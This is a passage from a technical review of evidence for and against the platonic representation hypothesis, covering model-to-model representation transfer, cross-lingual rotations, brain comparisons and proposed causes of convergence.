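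Training on the prediction task seems to have created some of the agreement between the predictors, although the vision networks that fed them already resembled each other. After one pass, the predictors were usually less alike than those vision networks. They then often became more alike, without generally becoming more like their own vision networks. Further training, up to about 50 passes, sometimes increased the agreement and sometimes reduced it.

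ResNet's poor results could mean either that weak models fail to converge or that architecture matters. With ResNet, the system succeeded in only 26% of block-pushing trials, compared with 90% for the reference. In the maze, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than with the three larger DINOv2 networks, but its predictor was still less similar to the reference than theirs were. Weak performance therefore cannot fully explain ResNet's lower similarity.

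Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. The table shows how often the hybrids succeeded.

| First layers | Last layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

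All the combinations worked in the maze, but on the wall task the hybrids with MAE's first layers almost always failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning, but that is unlikely to fully explain the failures, because the intact MAE model succeeded in 56% of trials. Its early layers must have contained useful information that the other models' later layers could not use, even with an adapter.

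Robotics remains an exception after these experiments because, for each task, all the predictors learned from the same simulated environment with the same objective. A real test would compare models trained on different robots, with different sensors and bodies.

### Narrow systems

The models of molecules and materials are also narrow systems, but most of them perform closely related tasks. Their agreement therefore does not rule out the second exception, which concerns systems whose tasks have little in common, such as predicting protein structures and keeping a car in its lane.

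One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small organic molecules accurately but had little in common with the other accurate models. It was trained only on such molecules, and Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it found a solution that works only in its own domain. In support, they note that Orb V3, the model most similar to the other good ones, does much better than MACE-OFF on a broader chemical benchmark.

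But Orb V3 and most of the other models learned from materials, so MACE-OFF may look unusual simply because it learned from organic molecules. MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but learned from materials, also ended up far from MACE-OFF.

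## Swapping and translating representations between models

The failed MAE hybrids show that a network can hold useful information in a form that another network cannot use. Similarity scores can miss this because rotating a model's representations does not change its kernel. If one model represents an item as (1, 0), a rotated copy may represent it as (0, 1). A layer that uses the first coordinate would then get 1 from one model and 0 from the other.

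The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares versions of the Pythia language models with different random starts, using a sparse autoencoder for each. The autoencoders' features looked almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. But when one model's autoencoder reconstructed the other model's vectors, it did worse than always guessing the average vector. After a rotation, the reconstruction scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

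Translated vectors can closely match a second model's own vectors without improving its performance. Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M and reached a cosine similarity of about 0.97, but inserting the translated vectors did not improve the larger model's answers to questions that require several steps of reasoning. The smaller model may have contained little useful information that the larger one lacked.

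A transfer test checks this directly by putting one model's internal state into another model and observing what the second model does.

### Plato's Key

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, ran such a test on 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Given "The capital of Germany is", the recipient model normally answers "Berlin". The researchers took the donor model's vector at the word "France", rotated and scaled it, and replaced the recipient's vector at "Germany" with the result. The recipient then answered "Paris".

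The title refers to a common account of how language models recall facts. The early and middle layers build a "key" at the last token of the subject, and later layers use it to look up the answer, or "value", in the model's weights. If the key is replaced with one from another model, the recipient model should still look up the value in its own weights.

The test used 20 pairs of models and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors.

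1. Keep only the facts that both models recall, and split them by subject into training, validation and test sets.
2. Record both models' keys for the training facts, of which there were fewer than 5,000.
3. Fit a rotation and a scale that carry the donor's keys onto the recipient's.
4. Choose the donor layer and recipient layer that work best on the validation facts.
5. Swap keys on the test facts, and count how often the recipient generates the donor's answer.

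If $z_A$ is the donor's key, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average keys, the recipient gets

$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + sR\,(z_A - \mu_A), \qquad s = \frac{\lVert \tilde{Z}_B \rVert_F}{\lVert \tilde{Z}_A \rVert_F}$$

where $\tilde{Z}_A$ and $\tilde{Z}_B$ hold the centred training keys, one per column. The scale $s$ gives the rotated keys roughly the same spread as the recipient's own. The rotation $R$ is the one that brings the two sets of keys closest together. For models of equal width,

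$$\lVert R\tilde{Z}_A - \tilde{Z}_B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert \tilde{Z}_A \rVert_F^2 + \lVert \tilde{Z}_B \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(\tilde{Z}_B^\top R \tilde{Z}_A)$$

Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best rotation maximizes it. Singular value decomposition factors the table of products as $\tilde{Z}_B \tilde{Z}_A^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace equals $\text{tr}(U^\top R V\, \Sigma)$. No entry of the rotation matrix $U^\top R V$ can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives $R = UV^\top$. This method needs no gradual training and also works between models of different widths. The resulting $R$ may include reflections.

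The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34% to 46%. Inserting the recipient's own "France" key gave a median of only 55%, probably because traces of "Germany" from earlier layers can still reach later words. The rotated key thus reached about three quarters of the success rate possible with this kind of swap. Controls, including random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled pairs, never exceeded 2.2%.

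More flexible maps rarely worked better. The table shows how some of them compared with the rotation across the 20 pairs of models.

| Map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (any linear map), rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after evening out the spread in each direction | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Small trained network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
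| Same rotation, least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Ridge regression does worse than the rotation mostly because its vectors are too short. A least-squares fit shrinks its predictions when the match is imperfect, and the recipient model seems to need a key of normal length. With its vectors rescaled, ridge regression did about as well as the rotation.

A successful rotation is stronger evidence of convergence than successful stitching. Unlike a stitching layer, a rotation preserves the kernel, so it can only work well if the two models' centred kernels already agree in the parts that matter for the task.

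Cheng and colleagues also chained rotations, from model A to B and then from B to C. The chain kept a median of 99% of the success of rotating directly from A to C, which suggests that all three models share the same usable structure rather than each pair sharing a different one.

In another test, a rotated donor key recovered 18% of what the researchers call dark memories, facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. They conclude that recall can fail because of a poor key rather than missing knowledge. But the donor's vector at "France" may already contain some of the answer "Paris", in which case the recipient would partly be reading the answer from the donor instead of looking it up.

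The experiment supports claim 1, that models are similar, but gives little support to claim 2, that similarity rises with capability. Among the seven models that served as donors to Llama-3.1-8B, the largest, Gemma-2-27B, had the lowest success rate, 35%, while Llama-3.2-3B reached 45%. The donors were also trained on the same kind of web text, in which statements about capitals and authors are much the same.

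### Models that learned different languages

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overlap by comparing language models that had each learned one language from separate text. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the main models' non-English training data. The researchers used translated sentences to fit rotations between the models' vectors, then used the rotations to match sentences with their translations, for example to find the French counterpart of an English sentence. Across 36 language pairs, the closest match was correct 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without a rotation. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks scored about 81%, although they brought the vectors closer together on average.

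The same rotations also transferred facts between models. The researchers took the English model's states at a country's name, rotated them, and inserted them into models of five other languages. The donor country's capital became more likely in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% when the states came from the receiving model itself. Random vectors with the same overall statistics scored about 50%, and unrotated English states scored lower.

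These percentages are much higher than the 41% in *Plato's Key*, but the test is easier. It counts any increase in the probability of the donor's answer as a success, even if the model would still give its original answer. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the states in many layers at once and reported results for the starting layer that worked best for each language.

The result is still better evidence that the similarity comes from something beyond shared training text, because a French model and a Chinese model are trained on few of the same sentences. It also supports claim 2 more directly, since the models' CKA similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. The models trained on 100 megabytes or more were also larger, so data alone does not explain the rise.

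### How much of the representation transfers

As with the 3D shapes and captions, a fitted map can succeed even if two representations share only a small part. Suppose two models use 1,000 dimensions each, and 250 of them match after a rotation. If recalling a capital depends only on those 250, swapping keys will work perfectly, even if the other 750 are unrelated between the models.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Plato's Key*, a rotation that used only 256 principal components per model kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's success, so most of the usable information about these facts lies in a small part of the space. In the monolingual models, the mismatch left after the rotation was spread over many directions, mostly outside the receiving model's main ones. Neither test shows that the models agree along these remaining directions.

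The shared part appears to be much smaller between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce a particular word. They did the same for each class in 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. They then fitted a rotation from word directions to class directions on almost 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a rotated word direction to a classifier's internal vectors should make the classifier more likely to report the object that the word names.

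It did so for all 437 pairs of models. On average, a rotated direction multiplied the odds of the target class relative to the other classes by about 20, while the classifier's own direction would have multiplied them by about 700,000. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated direction had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. The reverse test, from classifiers to language models, gave 20%. An unrestricted linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so the restriction to rotations was not the main problem.

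About two thirds of the effect on the classifiers was also common to closely related classes. For example, a direction for one breed of dog would mostly make the classifier more likely to predict dogs in general. This resembles the finding by Koepke and colleagues that vision and language models share coarse structure more than fine detail.

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so language shaped the classifiers' categories. DINOv2, which learned without labels, showed no such agreement with language models. It scored 0.140, lower than a network with random layers (0.174). The method may not suit DINOv2, which has no classes of its own and needed an added classifier. Still, this kind of transfer between vision and language may depend on human labels.

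It is also unclear why rotations work so well between language models. Standard next-word training has been proven to fix a representation only up to an invertible linear map. A stronger theorem does give a rotation, but it applies to joint-embedding models, which predict one view's representation from another's. Murphy and Brostow suggest that language models differ by a rotation because the models have learned the same relations between concepts, as the platonic hypothesis predicts, but did not test this explanation.

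### Matching images and words without examples

All these maps required matched examples, such as the same fact in two models. If the kernels of a vision model and a language model were similar enough, one could work out the matches from the kernels alone. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with classes of objects. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many pictures of each class, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming it. This gave two tables of distances, $X$ and $Y$, with the classes in an unknown order. They then looked for the pairing $\pi$ that makes the tables most alike:

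$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \ell\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the mismatch between two distances. With the classes cat, dog and airplane, the airplane is easy to identify because it is far from both others. To tell the cat from the dog, one has to compare their distances to the airplane, and if these are equal, either pairing fits.

Ten classes can be paired in about 3.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. DINOv2 did best, matching 80% of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, two datasets with the same ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Random pairing would get 10% right on average.

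The researchers also tested larger problems, using classes from two sets of 100. Accuracy was high for some groups of up to about 40 classes, then fell as the groups grew larger. But the researchers had used the correct pairing to select groups on which the two models already agreed. The results therefore show that such groups exist, but not that blind matching would work on 40 arbitrary classes.

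In their most realistic test, Schnaus and colleagues sorted unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten words. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the pictures correctly. This is remarkable for a system that never saw a labelled picture, but the task was easier because the system had the list of ten words and the classes are broad and visually distinct. Averaging over each class also removes many of the details on which vision and language models disagree.

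Matching is much easier between two text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to translate one text encoder's vectors into another's without needing any text that both have encoded. A separate adapter for each encoder maps its vectors into a common space. In one test, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 99% of the time, and the average cosine similarity was 0.80. A simpler method reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 but almost never found the correct text, another case in which a high similarity score did not mean the method worked.

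### Using text to train vision models

Huh and colleagues predicted from their hypothesis that if images and text reflect the same world, text should help train a vision model even when no sentence describes any particular picture. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Better Together*. Phillip Isola is a senior author of both papers.

They first made a mathematical argument in which an image $X$ and a text $Y$ depend partly on the same unknown quantities $\theta_c$:

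$$X = A_c\theta_c + A_x\theta_x + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = B_c\theta_c + B_y\theta_y + \varepsilon_Y$$

Here $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ each affect only one modality, and the last terms are noise. Each observation adds information about $\theta_c$, whether or not the images and texts are paired. Suppose $\theta_c$ is a single number. Ten image measurements with a noise variance of 1 give an estimate with a variance of 0.1. Adding ten text measurements with a noise variance of 4 reduces it to 0.08. Text can help more than additional images if it reveals something that images never show.

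The argument assumes that one knows $A_c$ and $B_c$, which describe how the world appears in images and in text. This is a strong assumption, because a real network has to learn these relations, and without paired examples, the difficult part is learning how they correspond.

The researchers passed images and text alternately through a shared network. With a small DINOv2 model and text vectors from OpenLLaMA, average accuracy on nine image classification tasks rose from 81.54% to 83.99% when they retrained the whole vision model. With only one labelled picture per class and a fixed vision model, average accuracy rose from 45.52% to 51.36%. The gains were largest for similar-looking classes, such as car models, and accuracy fell slightly on one task.

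However, the researchers generated this text from templates about the classes in each task, and gave pictures and sentences the same class labels. A picture of a beagle was therefore linked to a sentence about beagles only through their shared label. The researchers also started the classifier from the average text vector of each class. Semantically unrelated data brought no improvement.

In the experiments without labels, which are a fairer test, text improved accuracy on all eight datasets, by 0.35 to 3.62 percentage points. The largest gain was in detecting sarcasm in television clips, where the text was dialogue from the same collection of clips. These results support the prediction for text on closely related subjects.

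Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing general text when they initialized an image classifier with the weights of BERT, a language model. It did better on ImageNet than a classifier that started from random weights. What BERT learned about the world from text may have carried over to images, but trained weights may also be easier to train further, whatever they encode. Comparing BERT with a network trained on artificial sequences that have grammar but no meaning would help separate the two explanations.

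## Comparisons with the brain

Engineers borrow designs, training methods and datasets from one another, which could explain why their networks develop similar representations. The brain evolved, and it learns from a lifetime of experience instead of a downloaded dataset. If networks still come to resemble it, shared engineering is a less likely explanation for the similarity.

The brain is not a fully independent case, since engineers borrowed early ideas for convolutional networks from the visual cortex, and experimenters usually test both networks and brains with photographs that people took and selected. Huh and colleagues mention the brain only briefly, as further support for their hypothesis. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) derive a prediction from the hypothesis in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. If models are approaching a representation of reality, and the brain has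 one too, larger and more capable models should be more brain-like.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

In a typical experiment, people look at pictures in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers run the same pictures through a network and fit a linear formula that predicts each voxel's response from the network's vectors. If $X$ holds the vectors and $Y$ the responses, ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

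$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the formula from fitting noise. Researchers then predict the responses to pictures they left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the encoding score.

As with other trained linear maps, the regression weights can amplify a part of the representation that barely affects the kernel. Suppose a network represents each picture as $(10a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and each is either 1 or −1. The weights 0 and 1 perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to $b$, although $b$ accounts for only 1% of the variance in the network's vectors. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the regression can use many such minor parts.

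### The dimensions that networks share with the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined which parts of a network resemble the brain. They split each layer's representation into principal components and gave every component, or dimension, two scores:

$$\text{universality}_d = \underset{m}{\text{median}}\; r_{d,m}, \qquad \text{brain similarity}_d = \underset{s}{\text{mean}}\; r_{d,s}$$

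Here $r_{d,m}$ measures how well ridge regression predicts dimension $d$ from the activity of another network $m$, and $r_{d,s}$ measures how well it predicts $d$ from the brain activity of person $s$. If three other networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its universality is 0.8. The brain comparison predicts the network's activity from the brain's, which reverses the usual direction.

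The brain data came from eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs, with about 15,000 voxels of visual cortex per person. Chen and Bonner calculated the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity in each of four sets of networks.

| Networks | What differs between them | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation, controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18 | Random start | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
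| 19 image classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. A small subset scored high on both, and hardly any were brain-like but specific to a few networks. What these networks share with the brain therefore seems to depend little on the details of architecture and training task. The last column is adjusted for the tendency of high-variance components to be more universal, which explains much of the correlation but not all of it.

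The correlation between universality and brain similarity was highest in the untrained networks, but their universal dimensions were much less brain-like than those of trained networks. In the untrained networks, brain similarity rose consistently with universality, but only slightly. Their random filters mostly shared simple features, such as broad gradients of light. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. The similarities these dimensions assigned to pairs of photographs had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between the photographs' captions, compared with 0.05 for the untrained networks and zero for the 100 least universal dimensions.

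Chen and Bonner then reduced each trained network to its 10 or 5 most universal dimensions and compared it with the visual cortex using RSA, which correlates rankings of distances. The scores improved slightly on average. This is stronger evidence than the shared directions between 3D shapes and captions, because Chen and Bonner chose the dimensions by comparing each network with other networks, without using the brain data. Flexible regression doesn't explain the relationship between universality and brain similarity, because it also appeared when they matched each dimension to a single voxel or network unit.

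However, a score that barely changes when nearly all dimensions are removed is not sensitive to most of them. The result therefore shows that a few broad dimensions produce most of the measured similarity, but it provides little evidence about whether the brain shares the rest.

Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for red pixels, but that dimension would have little to do with the brain. Their main sets of trained networks all learned from ImageNet or a reduced version of it. In a preliminary check, four networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places also shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions were again the most brain-like.

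### What the universal dimensions represent

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, searched for shared dimensions in 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They ran 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object through each model, built a table $S$ of the similarities between all pictures, and approximated it with 50 dimensions:

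$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ describes one picture with 50 non-negative numbers. If there were only two dimensions, "animal" and "outdoors", a picture of a dog might have the values 0.9 and 0.4, and a picture of a cat 0.8 and 0.1. Their similarity would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76. Dimensions can add to a similarity but never cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret.

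Mahner and colleagues matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. They scored each dimension's universality as its average squared cosine similarity to its matches, corrected for chance by shuffling the pictures. The highest score was 0.54, well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, which is the agreement between repeated decompositions of the same model.

The researchers asked online participants to label 1,059 of the dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. Participants labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions "semantic" or "both". In the most universal tenth of all dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth, 71% was between pictures of the same kind.

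Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions did not contribute more to a model's similarity table than model-specific ones. This seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that universal dimensions tended to have high variance. But Chen and Bonner included thousands of minor components, while Mahner and colleagues kept only the 50 dimensions that best reproduced each table. Many of a model's important dimensions are apparently specific to that model.

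Mahner and colleagues used each model's 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites in two macaques. The sites were in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps monkeys recognise objects. Models with higher average universality predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.74. These models were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

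Part of these correlations may come from 25 narrowly trained models with very low universality. Mahner and colleagues also compared dimensions within each model, which avoids this problem. They split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half. The universal half predicted IT activity better, and it predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the specific half and 33% for guessing.

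### Which models have universal dimensions

The average universality of a model's dimensions was almost uncorrelated with the model's number of parameters (0.08) and its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Neither architecture nor training on a larger version of ImageNet had a significant effect. Seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had more similar universality scores than seven randomly chosen models would.

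This is a problem for Huh and colleagues' explanation, which attributes convergence to broader training tasks, larger networks and a preference for simple solutions. If larger networks converge, they should share more dimensions with other networks. The absence of this trend is consistent with Gröger and colleagues' finding that global similarity barely rises with capability once similarity due to chance is removed.

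The evidence against an effect of the training objective is weaker. Mahner and colleagues compared ten networks trained without labels. Those trained with contrastive learning scored much higher than the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). With so few networks, only a very large effect could have been significant.

The 25 narrowly trained models provide a clearer test because they had the same architecture and training pictures but each learned a different task. Dimensions were most universal in networks trained to classify objects or scenes, and least universal in a network trained to remove noise from images. The average universality score for each group of tasks was between 0.05 and 0.12, while the median for the full set of models was 0.22. So the training objective matters, and the low scores are what one would expect if broader tasks drive convergence.

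Averaging over all 162 models could also hide some convergence among the best ones. If strong models grew more similar to each other but not to weak models, their universality scores would rise only a little. Calculating universality among only the strongest models would show whether this happens.

### Training the same network in different ways

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affect their similarity to the brain. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying the network's size, the amount of training and the type of images used for training. They compared the networks with fMRI recordings and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

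Training the largest network raised its average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09. An untrained network therefore already achieved a third of the final score, which shows how much a regression can extract from a network that has learned nothing. Size had a smaller effect:

| Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

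These four networks had the same training data and objective, so the rise is better evidence for claim 2, that similarity rises with capability, than a survey of unrelated models would be. But a fiftyfold increase in size improved the score by only 11%. Some of this gain could come from the longer vectors of larger networks, which give the regression more predictors. The gains were largest in high-level brain areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex.

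To test the effect of the training images, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

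Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday photographs resemble what human brains have learned from. If so, the representation a network converges on depends on which part of the world its training images show, and a network can model satellite images well without becoming more like human vision. But the people were scanned while viewing everyday scenes, which were unfamiliar to the networks trained on satellite or cell images. Scanning people while they view satellite images too would help show whether these networks represent images differently from the brain or just lack training on the kind of images used in the test.

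### Language models and the length of their vectors

López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models and brains, published between 2023 and 2025, and found that most of the evidence supports the platonic hypothesis. Larger and better models tend to predict brain activity more accurately, as do models trained on both images and text. In one of the studies, by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, each doubling of model size raised the encoding score by about the same amount.

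In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers predicted brain activity from a model's vectors, so larger models could again score higher because their vectors are longer. Lin, Zhu and Schuler controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length, and counting only the improvement from training. The advantage of larger models then shrank or even reversed. As with CKA, longer vectors can increase measured similarity even when the model hasn't learned more.

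Other results in the review weaken the case for a link between capability and brain similarity. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, were about as brain-like as models trained on billions. Further training made them better at predicting text but not at predicting brain activity. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved brain similarity by 6% on average, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they controlled for model size.

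The evidence that models and brains share some structure is stronger. Zada and colleagues compared BERT models each trained on a single language and found that their vectors were similar after a rotation. The models could also predict brain activity in speakers of the other languages with little loss of accuracy. These results are hard to explain by the vocabulary or grammar of any one language.

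### Where networks and the visual cortex differ

Neuroscientists are still debating whether models that predict brain activity also help explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about this question. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) collects evidence that the platonic hypothesis is not exactly true of the brain. If it were, neuroscientists could simply wait for AI models to improve to get better models of the brain.

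Networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in IT cortex, and this share has hardly changed in ten years. Mineault calls this the predictive gap, the most obvious difference between networks and brains. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that vision networks more than about 70% accurate predict these neurons worse than less accurate networks do. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data keeps making networks behave more like people, but the networks' similarity to neurons levels off. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains are not converging.

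The small gains in DINOv3 are compatible with a plateau across the field. Noise in the recordings does not fully explain the gap, at least in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system. Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System* reports that Cowley and colleagues trained networks directly on the responses of macaque V4 neurons. These networks outperformed competing models by more than 30%, so the neurons' responses contained predictable structure that the other models had missed.

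The other difference is that networks seem to have many dimensions that the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar found that predicting a network's units from neurons is harder than predicting neurons from the network. Mineault suggests that some of the extra dimensions are brittle features that don't generalise well. This fits the finding that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool them) were easier to predict from neurons. But electrodes record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in an area, so some of the missing dimensions may exist in unrecorded cells.

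Mineault argues that a small shared core can coexist with many model-specific dimensions, because the methods Chen and Bonner used mainly register directions with high variance. The brain's own code also has many dimensions. Stringer and colleagues found that in mouse V1, the variance along the $n$th principal component falls roughly as $1/n$. If such a code has 1,000 components, the first ten contain

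$$\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{10} 1/n}{\sum_{n=1}^{1000} 1/n} \approx \frac{2.93}{7.49} \approx 39\%$$

of the variance. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in macaque V1. If it also holds in human visual cortex, networks could match the brain's ten main dimensions perfectly and still differ in most of the variance.

### Does a small shared core support convergence?

The choice of test pictures probably makes the core look more important than it is. Ordinary photographs fall into obvious groups, such as animals, food and buildings, and any system that separates these groups will produce roughly the same pattern of similarities between pictures. Universal dimensions mostly represent such groups. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the researcher Binxu Wang warns that pictures chosen by people may miss the patterns to which visual neurons respond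 most strongly. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used the neurons' responses to guide an image generator. Researchers can also look for pictures on which models disagree, an approach Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026).

Comparisons between people show that closer agreement is possible. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that different people's fMRI representations have nearly the same distances between items, so a purely geometric transformation can translate one person's representations into another's. People also share anatomy and much of their development, so this agreement need not come from the outside world alone.

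The shared core is good evidence for claim 1, that models are similar, and extends it to the brain, which no one engineered. But it doesn't show that the similarity is growing. If networks and brains were converging on one representation, more capable networks should share more dimensions with each other and predict neural activity better. Mahner and colleagues found no sign that more capable networks share more dimensions, and progress in predicting neural activity has largely stalled. For now, the shared core looks more like a limit on convergence than an early stage of it.

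Harder tests could change this. Researchers could repeat Chen and Bonner's reduction with pictures from a single category, such as dogs, and with networks of increasing capability. If convergence extends to fine detail, stronger networks should need more of their universal dimensions to reach their full similarity to the brain.

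## Three proposed reasons for convergence

More capable networks do not clearly share more dimensions with each other or with the brain. Huh and colleagues nevertheless expect models to grow more alike, and they derive this from how training works. Training searches a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ for the one that does best on the data:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f, x)\big] + \mathcal{R}(f)$$

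The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $f$ performs its tasks, and $\mathcal{R}$ penalizes complicated solutions. Adding tasks makes a low loss harder to achieve, a larger network expands $\mathcal{F}$, and $\mathcal{R}$ favors the simplest of the functions that fit equally well. Shared hardware and research habits could also make models alike, but the three reasons above would apply even to laboratories that shared neither.

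### Task generality

Every task rules out some representations. A representation that serves ten tasks also serves any five of them, so the ten tasks can't have more solutions than the five. General-purpose models have to perform many tasks, so fewer representations will work for them. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. They count next-word prediction, contrastive learning, and filling in hidden parts of images each as many tasks in one.

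The second step in the argument is that, with enough data, a model that does well on its dataset also does well on the world the dataset came from. The few representations that remain should therefore capture how that world is structured.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had earlier called the first step the contravariance principle. They argued that, for a network of a given size, hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, and that the solutions to hard tasks resemble each other more.

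The counting argument only works if the larger set of tasks contains the smaller one. Two general models may have learned different tasks, so the same representations may not be available to both. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proposes a condition that would fill this gap, namely that each model's tasks together span the space of the underlying data. On this view, what the tasks cover matters more than how many there are, because a hundred tasks about the colour of objects would not make a model represent their weight.

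Reducing the number of possible solutions also does not necessarily make the remaining ones more similar. For example, requiring a point in a plane to lie on a certain line rules out almost every point, but two points on that line can still be any distance apart.

### Capacity

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a best representation exists for the training objective. A larger class of functions is more likely to contain that representation or one close to it. With enough data and a good search method, large networks of different designs should all get close to this optimum, while small networks get only as close as their designs allow. If the networks have different objectives, the argument also requires those objectives to have similar optima.

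However, a larger class also contains more functions that are almost as good as the best one. Unless the optimum is unique, extra capacity could make networks more varied. Huh and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what would stop a billion-parameter network from detecting dogs in an overcomplicated way of its own, and they answer with their third hypothesis.

### Simplicity bias

Deep networks tend to find simple functions that fit the data. Engineers encourage this with weight decay, which penalises large weights, but networks show the tendency even without it. Huh and colleagues add that the tendency grows stronger with network size. Larger networks could therefore converge on a smaller set of solutions, even though more are available to them.

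What counts as simple depends on the network's building blocks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that draw pictures, in which some neurons compute a bell curve. One such neuron can produce a pattern with left-right symmetry, because a bell curve has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so producing this symmetry takes two of them, as in $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Most large models today are transformers and may well share a standard of simplicity. If they do, some of their agreement comes from their design rather than from the world.

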